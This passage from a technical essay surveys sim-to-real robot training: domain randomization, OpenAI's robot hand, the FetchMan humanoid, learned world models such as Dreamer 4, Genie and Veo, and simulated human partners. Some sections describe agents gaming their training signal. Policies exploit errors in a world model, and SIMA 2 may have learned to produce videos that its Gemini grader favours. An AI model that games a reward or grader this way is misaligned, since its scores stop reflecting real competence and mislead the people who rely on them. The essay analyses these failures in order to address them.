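A simulator also needs a place for the robot to work, and *real-to-sim* methods build one from recordings of a real place. Software turns video from several angles into a three-dimensional model of the room, and some newer methods can guess an object's full shape from a single photograph. Other software estimates what pictures don't show directly, such as how heavy a chair is. A renderer then produces what the robot's cameras would see from any position.

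Appearance is the easiest part of a real scene to reproduce in simulation. A picture of a closed cupboard doesn't show whether the door swings or slides, and neither does a recording in which nobody opens it. A robot that only has to cross the room doesn't need this information, but for one that has to open the cupboard, recent methods rely on guesses based on general knowledge of cupboards or video of someone using one. Aljalbout and colleagues consider these guesses a reasonable start but still see a considerable gap between them and reality.

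Engineers can also avoid sensor inputs and movements that are hard to simulate. Depth images usually transfer better than colour images, which are hard to render convincingly. Slow movements transfer better than fast ones because delays and motor errors matter less. In an OpenAI project discussed below, a robot hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but the policy never used them because their readings changed with air pressure and temperature as well as force, and the team could not simulate that. Leaving out touch made transfer easier, but Brooks considers it the most important sense for a hand.

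### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomization*, the second approach, trains one policy in many simulators with different settings, in the hope that the real world will fall within their range. Jakobi's robots of 1997 learned in much this way. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to modern image recognition. They trained a network on simulated pictures of objects covered in random, unrealistic textures, so it had to rely on shape rather than colour or pattern. It could then locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

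For a policy, the training objective becomes:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

At the start of each attempt, the program draws simulator settings ξ from a distribution ν and keeps them fixed until the next reset. J_ξ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under those settings. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average J_ξ(π) over settings drawn from ν.

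A policy that performs best on average across randomized simulations can still perform poorly in some of them. For example, a robot may have to lift boxes that look identical but weigh either one kilogram or five. If it can react only to its latest camera image, it must grip every box the same way, and will crush the light ones or drop the heavy ones. If it has a memory, it can lift a box slightly, sense how it responds and adjust its grip. Randomization can therefore teach a policy with memory to detect the conditions it is in and adapt to them, as well as to work across a range of conditions.

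In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand. The policy had to turn a block in the palm to a series of requested orientations, and each attempt ended when it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed fifty. The team varied the masses from half to one and a half times their measured values, friction by up to 30% either way, and joint damping from about a third to three times its measured value. They also added delays, pushed the block at random and occasionally froze the simulated position sensors.

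The median was 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand. The ten real attempts ranged from 1 to 50 turns, so a single video of the robot could have been very misleading. The median on the real hand was zero for a policy trained without randomization, and 3.5 for one trained with full randomization but no memory. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, the team could tell from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

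The policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single simulator, and about a hundred to reach the same level with everything randomized. Most of the hand's simulated practice therefore went into coping with variation rather than learning to turn a block.

### Widening the range automatically

Someone still has to choose the randomization ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may not include real-world conditions, and ranges that are too wide may prevent the policy from learning at all. OpenAI's follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), introduced *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which begins with a single, unrandomized environment and widens the ranges as the policy succeeds.

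The team compared the methods on the old block task. These are the average numbers of turns, out of a maximum of 50, with 500 attempts in simulation and ten on the hand for each newly tested policy:

| Policy | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
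| New policy, ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, ADR, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The 2018 policy performed much worse even though it hadn't changed, presumably because the team had since altered both the hand and the simulator. A successful transfer may therefore last only as long as the robot stays the same. Of the two policies with equal training time, the one with manually chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test used the same ranges it had trained on, but the ADR policy did about five times better in reality.

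The Rubik's cube was harder, because the team could not model its internal friction accurately and did not try to. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, while the team kept changing the simulator and the network. The hand received each turn as an instruction, so it had to handle the cube but not work out the solution. The test was one fixed sequence of 26 turns, more than most scrambled cubes need. Using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face, the hand got at least halfway in six of ten attempts and finished twice. When it relied on cameras for the face angles, it got halfway twice and never finished.

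The effect of randomization is clearest in the network that estimates the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomization, the network had an average error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is too large to be useful. Training with randomization raised the error on simulated images to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real ones to 7.8 degrees.

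The policy also adapted during an attempt. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones in the same attempt. When the team erased the policy's memory halfway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. On the real hand, the policy could still make several turns with a rubber glove over the fingers or with some fingers tied together, though the team did not measure how reliably.

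### When randomization is enough

These experiments don't explain why training for a good average should produce a policy that does well in one particular world. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that it can, under certain conditions. They measure a policy's shortfall against the best policy for the real world:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathrm{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{real}}$$

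V*_real is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve in reality, and V^π_real is this policy's expected reward there. A robot that fails everywhere has a large shortfall but a small performance gap.

Suppose there are M simulators, all equally likely in training, and one of them matches reality exactly. The proof begins with a short argument about averages:

1. Imagine a careful policy that falls at most C points short of the best possible score in every one of the M simulators.
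2. The randomized policy has the highest average score, so its average shortfall is also at most C.
3. Its shortfalls therefore add up to at most MC. None of them can be negative, so the one in the real world is at most MC.

It remains to show that a careful policy with a small C exists. If the simulators differ clearly enough, the policy can do a few experiments to find out which one it is in and then act perfectly. The cost of the experiments barely grows with the length of the task. If some simulators are almost indistinguishable, it may never be sure, but it can still learn enough while working to give this bound:

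$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})=O\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right)$$

H is the number of steps in the task, and D is the *diameter*, the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states farthest apart. Ignoring the logarithm, a task a hundred times longer has only ten times the shortfall, so the loss per step shrinks as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than the square root of H.

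The guarantee requires that the real world be among the simulators, that training find the best policy, and that the policy have a memory. The diameter must also be limited, so the agent can always get back from wherever it ends up. Otherwise, the shortfall can be proportional to the length of the whole task, because the agent may do something irreversible while it is still learning which world it is in. For example, a robot that breaks a glass while learning how fragile it is can't undo the damage. Walking meets the diameter condition reasonably well, at least for a robot that can get up after a fall.

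Engineers usually draw each setting from a continuous range, so the chance of matching the real world exactly is zero. The proof then requires that small changes in the settings change the policy's score only slightly. It also divides C by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If ten settings each have an even chance of being close, all ten are close only about once in a thousand draws, and the guarantee becomes about a thousand times weaker. This is a good reason to measure the robot first and randomize around the measurements, as OpenAI did in 2018.

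The ADR results fit this theory only partly, since wider ranges helped the real hand. The first condition was probably false, which would explain this. Andrychowicz and colleagues had described the 2018 simulator as only a rough approximation of the real set-up, and OpenAI did not tune the later version by hand to match changes in the hardware, so probably none of its settings matched reality exactly. The policy seems to have learned from the wide variation to cope with differences that were not in the simulator. No theorem guarantees this, and it might not happen with a different task.

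### Teachers that can see more

Engineers can also use the simulator's exact values during training without making the finished policy depend on them. The simplest way is to give these values only to the value function, which the robot doesn't need after training. OpenAI trained its robot hands this way.

Another way is to train two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns first, with *privileged information* such as the exact friction under each foot. It learns quickly because it doesn't have to infer such details. The student receives only what the real robot's sensors would report and learns to copy the teacher's actions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues trained this way, with the student learning partly from the teacher and partly by trial and error.

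*Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), first used on a four-legged robot, has the student copy the teacher's description of the surroundings as well as benefit from its skill:

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses the privileged facts, such as the load on the robot's back and the slipperiness of the ground, into a short list of numbers.
2. A policy learns to walk using the robot's sensor readings and this list.
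3. A second network learns to estimate the list from the robot's recent movements and commands alone. The simulator supplies the correct answer each time, so this is ordinary prediction and requires no search for rewards.
4. On the real robot, the second network replaces the encoder and keeps updating its estimate as the robot walks.

If the robot steps onto oil, its feet move farther than its commands should have moved them. The estimated list of numbers changes, and the policy walks differently, while both networks' settings stay the same. The numbers need not represent friction and weight separately. If a heavy load and a weak motor call for the same gait, the list can represent both with the same numbers.

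Students have difficulty when the teacher's actions depend on information the students can't infer. *FetchMan*, a 2026 project at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates this problem and is also one of the better tests of what simulation can now do for humanoid robots.

### A humanoid that fetches a bowl

The simulation tools used to train humanoids to walk can also train them to dance and do backflips, but walking up to an object and picking it up is much less advanced. Two projects from 2025 transferred camera-based humanoid skills to real robots, one for opening doors and one for a repeated cycle of walking, placing, grasping and turning. Both trained in a narrow range of surroundings.

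Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, wanted a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot, to walk to a bowl and lift it in unfamiliar rooms. The teacher was a hand-written program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulation. It planned a path, walked the robot to the bowl, and then reached, descended, closed the gripper and lifted in a fixed sequence. The team ran it in about 150,000 simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and collected about 650 hours of successful demonstrations. They then trained a policy to imitate these demonstrations, with only the robot's two camera feeds and joint readings as input.

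With 5,000 demonstrations, the imitator succeeded in 40% of simulated tests, and with 50,000 it reached 67%. Tripling the number to 150,000 made no difference. Rayyan and colleagues attribute this limit to missing information about the phase of the task. The teacher could track when it had switched from walking to reaching, but the imitator received input from only one moment at a time and had to infer the phase. It often reached for the bowl from too far away. More demonstrations couldn't fix this because the imitator's inputs didn't include the phase. A short memory might have helped, but the team lacked the resources to test one.

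Trial and error in simulation helped. The team used GRPO, with each group of eight attempts starting from an identical state and a reward only for lifting the bowl. Success rose to 83% in simulation. On the real robot, it rose from 17 of 30 attempts to 22 of 30 (73.3%) with no real-world training. Most of the improvement came from walking close enough before reaching, while the grasp itself hardly changed.

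With only thirty attempts, chance could explain both the real-world improvement and the ten-point drop from simulation to reality. The 83% is probably inflated, because the team chose the version to deploy using the same hundred simulated tests that produced that figure. Still, 73.3% in unfamiliar rooms is a strong result for a humanoid trained this way.

This result covers only bowls, however. The policy controlled a separate, already trained walking program and could not change the robot's gait or brace against a heavy object. When the team extended the method to many kinds of objects, using 350,000 demonstrations, the success rate in simulation rose from 40% after imitation to 62% after trial and error. The real robot fetched several kinds of objects but was noticeably less reliable, and the team gives no success rate for it.

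The project also found that trial and error could not make up for too few demonstrations. When training started from the policy with 5,000 demonstrations, the success rate never rose above 42%. Rayyan and colleagues say that a weak policy produces too many groups in which every attempt fails. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy with a 40% chance of success in every scene would fail all eight attempts in fewer than 2% of groups. The policy for many objects also started at 40%, but it improved a great deal. The weaker policy may have nearly always succeeded in some scenes and never in others, or it may have learned too little from its demonstrations for trial and error to build on.

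Research on robotic hands relies on similar combinations. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), trial and error in simulation is still the main method for turning objects in the hand and for skills that need controlled force, because people find these hard to demonstrate. Language models now do some of the engineers' work. In one project, they wrote reward formulas that outperformed human experts' formulas in 83% of 29 simulated environments. In another, they chose randomization ranges that worked as well as those people chose.

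### The real data behind these results

A "zero-shot" policy gets no further training on the real robot, but these projects still used real-world data to set up their simulations. ANYmal's simulator contained a network trained on recordings of its motors, and Swift's contained recordings of the track on which it raced. OpenAI measured its robot hand before choosing what to randomize.

Rayyan and colleagues say they used no real-world data at any stage. That is true of the robot's own training, but the policy processes images with DINOv3, an image-recognition network already trained on a vast number of photographs. When they replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP, another network trained on photographs, success on the full task fell to none in ten real attempts, although it was still 42% in simulation. So the transfer depended heavily on what DINOv3 had learned from real images.

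Engineers also supply information about the real world. In the last step of the recipe from Aljalbout and colleagues, engineers test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. They learn something about the world from every failed test, even if nothing from the test enters the training data directly.

Other projects train a policy on simulated and real examples at the same time, which is called *joint training* or co-training. Simulation provides variety, such as thousands of kitchens, while real examples show how objects actually look and move. In one project that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, a policy trained on real data helped to train a teacher policy inside a simulated copy of the real scene. A student policy then learned from both practice in simulation and real demonstrations, and did better than with simulation alone. A million simulated examples could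 outweigh a hundred real ones, so the mixture needs some care. Another method gives less weight to simulated experience wherever it differs from the real recordings.

A robot can also continue learning by trial and error in the real world. Learning from scratch there is rarely practical, because it can take weeks or months and the robot may move violently. A policy trained in simulation gives it a much better start. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes hands that learned the basics of using scissors, pliers and staplers in simulation and then refined those skills on the real tools.

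The company Physical Intelligence trains its robots without a simulator. It starts with a model trained on demonstrations by people steering real robots, and in late 2025 it described a version, π*0.6, that improves with practice. The robot attempts a task while a person occasionally takes over to correct it. A value function then estimates which actions made success more likely, and the model learns to favour those. By the company's own measurement, this more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso. Because the robot practises on real objects, its skills don't have to transfer from simulation, but it can practise only in real time.

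Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less data to learn from, and he called the difference the "100,000-year data gap". He accepts that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but doubts that it can fill the gap for tasks done with hands. He would rather have engineers use conventional methods to build robots that are already useful, so that the robots can collect data while they work.

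A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night could record 100,000 years of experience in ten years. However, the robots would have to be useful before anyone would buy them, and if they all sorted parcels, most of the data they collected would be about that task.

Years are probably also the wrong unit. OpenAI's hand practised for 13,000 simulated years, more than a tenth of Goldberg's gap, and learned to handle one toy. FetchMan's imitation stage used less than a month of demonstrations, after which the robot could fetch a bowl in an unfamiliar room more than half the time. It needed so little data partly because other networks were already trained to see and walk, and partly because each demonstration took place in a different scene. Adding similar demonstrations beyond 50,000 brought no further improvement.

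## Simulators that are learned from video and data

A *world model* is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. Given what the agent has seen so far and its next action, it predicts what the agent will see next. Engineers don't have to specify how a sleeve bends or how a crowd parts around a robot. To let a robot practise folding shirts, for example, they can record a lot of folding instead of writing equations for cloth that run fast enough for millions of attempts.

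*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) gives practical reasons for learning a simulator from video. With a hand-written simulator, somebody has to find or build a digital copy of every object, and matching the simulated images to the real cameras can take months. A learned simulator handles laptops, towels and hands in the same way, by training on video of them.

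The disadvantage of a learned simulator is that it contains only the physics the network learned from its recordings. If no recording shows a mug falling off a table, its prediction of the fall is a guess.

### How a world model works

Dreamer 4 is the latest in a line of agents that train inside learned models. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built it for the video game *Minecraft*, using 2,541 hours of people playing, with a record of their key presses and mouse movements. It works like this:

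1. One network compresses each frame of video into a much smaller set of numbers, the *latent state*, from which it can redraw the picture.
2. A second network, the *dynamics model*, learns to predict the next latent state from the earlier ones and the player's actions.
3. A policy then practises inside the dynamics model. It starts from a moment in a recording, chooses an action, receives the predicted next state, and chooses again.
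4. Another learned component predicts the reward for each imagined state, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning as usual.

In its simplest form, the training objective for the dynamics model is to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|f_\theta(z_{1:t},a_{1:t})-z_{t+1}\right\|^2\right]$$

Here z_t is the latent state at step t, a_t is the action, and f_θ is the network's prediction of the next state. The formula averages the squared difference between the prediction and what happened in the recording.

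This works badly when the future is uncertain, because the prediction with the smallest average error is a compromise. For a tossed coin, it would be a blur of heads and tails. Dreamer 4 instead learns to remove noise. The program mixes random noise η into the true next state, and the network has to recover the original:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[w(\tau)\left\|f_\theta(\tilde z_{t+1},z_{1:t},a_{1:t})-z_{t+1}\right\|^2\right],\qquad \tilde z_{t+1}=(1-\tau)\,\eta+\tau z_{t+1}$$

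The number τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean state, and w gives more weight to the cleaner examples. To generate a new state, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four steps. Different noise leads to different results, so the coin comes up heads on one run and tails on another. (The full version also adds noise to the earlier states and teaches the network to take large cleaning steps.)

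A model like this can easily overestimate the agent's success. If the dynamics model had been trained mainly on successful diamond hunts, it might have produced diamonds whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained it on an even sample of the recordings and gave it no access to the agent's current task.

### What agents have learned inside a model

Finding a diamond in *Minecraft* takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned to do it without playing the game during training. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%.

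The agent found only seven diamonds in a thousand games, but no earlier agent had found any under these conditions. The best comparison is with agents that only imitated the recordings. One of them, which started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on a huge amount of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practising in the learned simulator also made the policy faster and helped most with the hardest items. So the policy learned something from its imagined attempts that it could not learn by copying people.

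The previous version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human recordings. However, it played the real game for 100 million steps and kept updating its model from the results. That is acceptable in a game, but a robot that took 100 million clumsy steps in a kitchen would destroy much of it.

Simple skills need far less real experience. In the 2022 DayDreamer project, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour by practising in a model that it built from its own movements. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on recordings of robots, and a person could then steer a robot inside the model to flip over a bowl or move a towel. However, they did not train a policy in the model and run it on a real robot.

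### Worlds generated on request

Dreamer 4's model covers a single game. GameNGen, a 2024 model from Google researchers, also covered only one, generating a playable version of the shooter *Doom* frame by frame. Other teams have since built models that generate a new world from a sentence or a picture and let a user move around in it.

DeepMind's Genie models show how quickly these have improved. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* reported in December 2024 that Genie 2 could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of its examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced worlds that ran at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. Genie 4, which DeepMind released to a small group of testers in October 2026, adds sound and people who move naturally and talk. According to The Indian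 Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it can hold a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. (The two announcements evidently count consistency differently.)

NVIDIA's competing family of models, Cosmos, is designed for robots and vehicles. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a version that handles language, images, video, sound and actions in one network. Its code and trained models are free to download. NVIDIA expects it to provide better training environments, but that depends on how others use it.

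The clearest experiment in training an agent in such a world is by DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*. SIMA 2 is a version of the Gemini language model that learned from recordings of people playing video games, and then by trial and error in games, to act with a keyboard and mouse. It had never trained in a generated world. The team put it into city scenes from Genie 3 and ran this loop:

1. A Gemini model looks at the scene and proposes a task that seems possible, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
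2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts.

The agent's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although the agent had not practised there. This suggests that it learned something general about getting around. Nobody had to build the scenes, choose the tasks or write the rewards by hand.

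However, the tasks were mainly about navigation, which suits Genie 3 because it offers only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Gemini also graded both the practice and the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning to produce videos that Gemini scores highly. A generated world consists only of pictures, so a program can't check for success as it can in *Minecraft*, by looking for the diamond in the player's inventory. The SIMA Team calibrated the scores against human preferences, which reduces this risk, and calls the Genie result preliminary. The team hasn't tested whether this practice helps a robot navigate a real building.

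### Testing robots in a video model

World models already look more useful for testing policies than for training them. The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings so that it could generate what a robot's four cameras would see, given a starting image and a planned sequence of arm positions. The team used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on tasks such as putting grapes into a lunch box, and compared the results with real trials. Including later tests, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

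The model ranked the eight versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects. The model predicted that the toys would harm the best policy's performance least and having to handle an unfamiliar object would harm it most, and real trials confirmed the order.

It also revealed dangerous behaviour without risk to anyone. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand on the way. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both mistakes on the real robot with props. This is probably the best current use of a learned simulator, because the model only has to reveal possible problems, which testers can then check in reality.

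Some later studies report even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 540 evaluations, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos, and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. *OSCAR* (2026) found a significant correlation for seven policies. But in both studies the video model received the first image and a sequence of actions from each policy, so the policies did not have to react to the generated images. These results show that the models can predict the outcome of a given sequence of actions. The Veo test was harder because each policy chose its next movement from the generated images, so one bad image could have led it to choose a wrong movement.

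A high correlation may also not hold for the next policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. An unusually inventive policy would probably do both, so the model may misrank it.

### How the models go wrong

Each frame that a world model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors carry over into later frames. Genie 2's pictures became blurrier the longer it ran. Genie 4 lasts longer, but SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that DeepMind admits details and objects can still shift, especially in long simulations or when the user moves around. Dreamer 4 reduces this drift by adding a little noise to its past frames, because the network has learned from noisy examples not to rely on every detail.

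World models can also lose track of objects that leave the frame. A hand-written simulator stores every object's position even when the object is out of view, but a video model can only use the frames that fit in its memory. Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, while that of earlier *Minecraft* models covered less than two. Genie 3's visual memory goes back about a minute, according to PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here*. If an agent puts keys in a drawer and comes back an hour later, the keys may be gone, and possibly the drawer too.

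Some errors in video models look realistic. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model reproduced a robot arm's movements very well but had trouble with what happened to the objects the arm touched. Hand-written simulators are also weak at contact, but their errors often look wrong, such as a hand sinking into a table, while a video model may show a convincing grasp that would not have held.

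Testing whether events turn out correctly is therefore more informative than testing whether they look real. *DreamTrue* (2026) did this with 240 sequences of robot actions whose outcomes were already known from a physics simulator. A standard world model tended to show failed grasps as successes. Based on a line fitted to its results, a policy that never succeeded would have had an estimated success rate of about 9%. After further training on *counterfactual* examples, which cover what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, the average error in the success rate fell from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. The physics simulator has errors of its own, so the error compared with reality could be larger.

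Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, inside several learned models of *Minecraft*. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in the largest version of Oasis, a model from the company Decart. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it often filled in a large structure that the player had not built. It had presumably learned that a few blocks in a row usually become a building, and it gave this pattern more weight than the player's actions. An agent could not learn to build a wall in such a world, because the wall would appear without the agent building it.

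### Why practice leads away from the data

As with hand-written simulators, these errors matter more in training than in testing. A learned model is reliable only near its data, and the reward can lead the agent outside that region. Suppose a model wrongly shows a grasp succeeding whenever the gripper comes in low from the left, because the people who made the recordings rarely approached objects that way. A policy that imitates those people will rarely use that approach either, but one that learns by trial and error in the model will find that the approach always succeeds there and use it every time.

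*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some version of this problem is nearly unavoidable. It calls a model *exploitable* if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. A policy's behavior is set by adjustable numbers called parameters. From any setting, one direction of change improves the score fastest in the model, and another improves it fastest in reality. Unless the two directions are the same, some change to the parameters raises the model's score and lowers the real one. The only exceptions are models in which all policies rank exactly as they do in reality, and trivial cases in which every policy gets the same score.

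Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the proof covers those too. The proof does assume a finite number of states and actions. More importantly, a model counts as exploitable if it reverses the ranking of just one pair of policies, and the difference between those two may be too small to matter.

The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next state at any step, and let ε be the largest reversal that the engineer will accept. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no larger reversal can occur if the horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most:

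$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the model misplaces 1% of the probability and the engineer accepts a reversal of one point, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or about half a second at *Minecraft*'s 20 frames a second. The horizon grows slowly as predictions improve, and extending it to 101 steps requires a model with a hundredth of the error. The proof builds on Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma and also describes a worst case, so many models will do better.

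### Keeping the agent where the model is right

One remedy is to make the agent pay for entering unfamiliar territory:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the reward the model predicts, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate u, engineers usually train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to be similar for situations that appear often in the recordings and to differ for the rest.

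*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried this with policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal, testing them in a physics simulator instead of on the robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model but visited states where the model was more uncertain. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in the simulator, but they also lowered the reward in the model, so the agent became more predictable partly by attempting less. The penalty also can't detect mistakes that all the networks share, which are likely when the networks have learned from the same recordings.

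Engineers can also keep imagined sequences short, so that errors have less time to build up. Dreamer 4 begins each sequence at a recorded moment and uses a value function to estimate the reward that would come after the sequence ends. This limits drift, but the value function also learns from imagined sequences, so it can pass on their errors. Dreamer 4 also penalizes its policy for moving too far from one trained to imitate the human players. The penalty probably contributes a lot to the agent's success in the real game, but it also makes the agent unlikely to discover a strategy very different from anything the recorded players did.

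The most reliable remedy is to repeatedly collect new data in real trials and refit the model, as engineers do with hand-written simulators. If the policy has been relying on a grasp that works only in the model, the grasp will fail in a real trial, and refitting on that data will correct the model. Dreamer 3 and DayDreamer both worked this way. But this brings back the slow, real-time trials and the risk of breakage that simulation was supposed to avoid, though with far fewer trials.

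*PROWL* (2026) tries to make each new piece of data more useful by training a second policy to find the world model's mistakes, with the model's prediction error as its reward. When the team constrained this policy only loosely, it turned the camera at about twice the normal speed, which produced large errors that the model learned nothing useful from. Keeping the policy closer to the way people play prevented this. An agent that searches for errors therefore has the same problem as one that searches for reward, because the most extreme behaviour scores well without being worth learning from.

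Developers can also add data until it covers more of what the agent might do, instead of keeping the agent close to the existing data. Dreamer 4's results suggest that most of the added data could be video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues hid the key presses and mouse movements for all but 100 of the 2,541 hours of gameplay, the model still gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that a full record of actions would have added, depending on the measure. In two regions of the game for which it had seen video but no actions, it predicted the effects of actions with 76% to 80% of the accuracy of a model that had the actions. Without any video of those regions, its predictions there were poor.

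A model could therefore learn from ordinary video how most of the world looks and moves, and learn from a much smaller set of recordings what a particular robot's commands do. But people mostly film things going right, so ordinary video shows relatively few of the mistakes that a child or an untrained robot often makes.

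## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

A simulator meant to give an AI agent anything like a childhood would have to contain people as well as objects. So would one meant to train a robot to hand somebody a cup, or a program to deal with customers' complaints.

The gap between simulated and real people differs in kind from the gap between simulated and real physics. Nobody has equations that predict how a tired customer will react to bad news. People also adapt to a robot, while a floor stays just as slippery however often the robot crosses it. Someone who has twice dodged the robot in a doorway will probably wait the third time. And people follow local conventions, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, that nobody could work out from the laws of motion.

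Researchers often treat the other person as part of the environment. If she takes action b in state s with probability π_H(b|s), the agent's chance of ending up in state s′ after its own action a is:

$$T_H(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_H(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

T stands for the physics, or the rules of a game. A simulator can get T exactly right and still mislead the agent if π_H is wrong. The formula also assumes that the person's choice depends only on the current state, but a real person remembers what the agent did last time.

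Engineers mostly use three kinds of stand-in:

- *Scripted figures* follow rules that somebody has written. A simulated pedestrian might walk along a fixed path and stop when anything comes within a metre.
- *Copies of the agent*, or earlier versions of it, take the other parts in *self-play*.
- *Prompted language models* receive a description of a person and what she wants, and write what she would say.

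Some projects also train a network to imitate recordings of people. Much of the best evidence on self-play comes from games, where the transition function T is exact because the game is a program. If an agent does worse with people than it did in training, the cause must be that people behave differently from its training partners.

### When practising against copies is enough

Self-play works best in two-player *zero-sum* games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π,σ) be the agent's average result when it plays strategy π and its opponent plays σ. An equilibrium strategy π* is one that does as well as possible against the opponent's best reply:

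$$\min_{\sigma}u(\pi^*,\sigma)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

In a balanced game this value is a draw, so an agent that uses π* will not lose on average to anyone and needs no model of human players. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random, with each option a third of the time, breaks even on average against a beginner, a champion or a machine.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two tiny games to show why this stops working when the players share a goal. In the competitive game, the agent makes the move that guarantees it 3 points against good play, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it makes the move that earns both players 8 points if its partner replies correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

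The guarantee also applies to the exact equilibrium, but in a large game training finds only an approximation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. It averaged 87% of the available points over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck, even though the players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Yet a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time, so DORA had serious weaknesses that the human players didn't find.

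### Many conventions that work equally well

Suppose there are k equally good conventions for doing something together, and people happen to use one of them. Self-play will settle on one too, but it has no reason to prefer the human one. If it settles at random, the chance of a match is:

$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1}{k}$$

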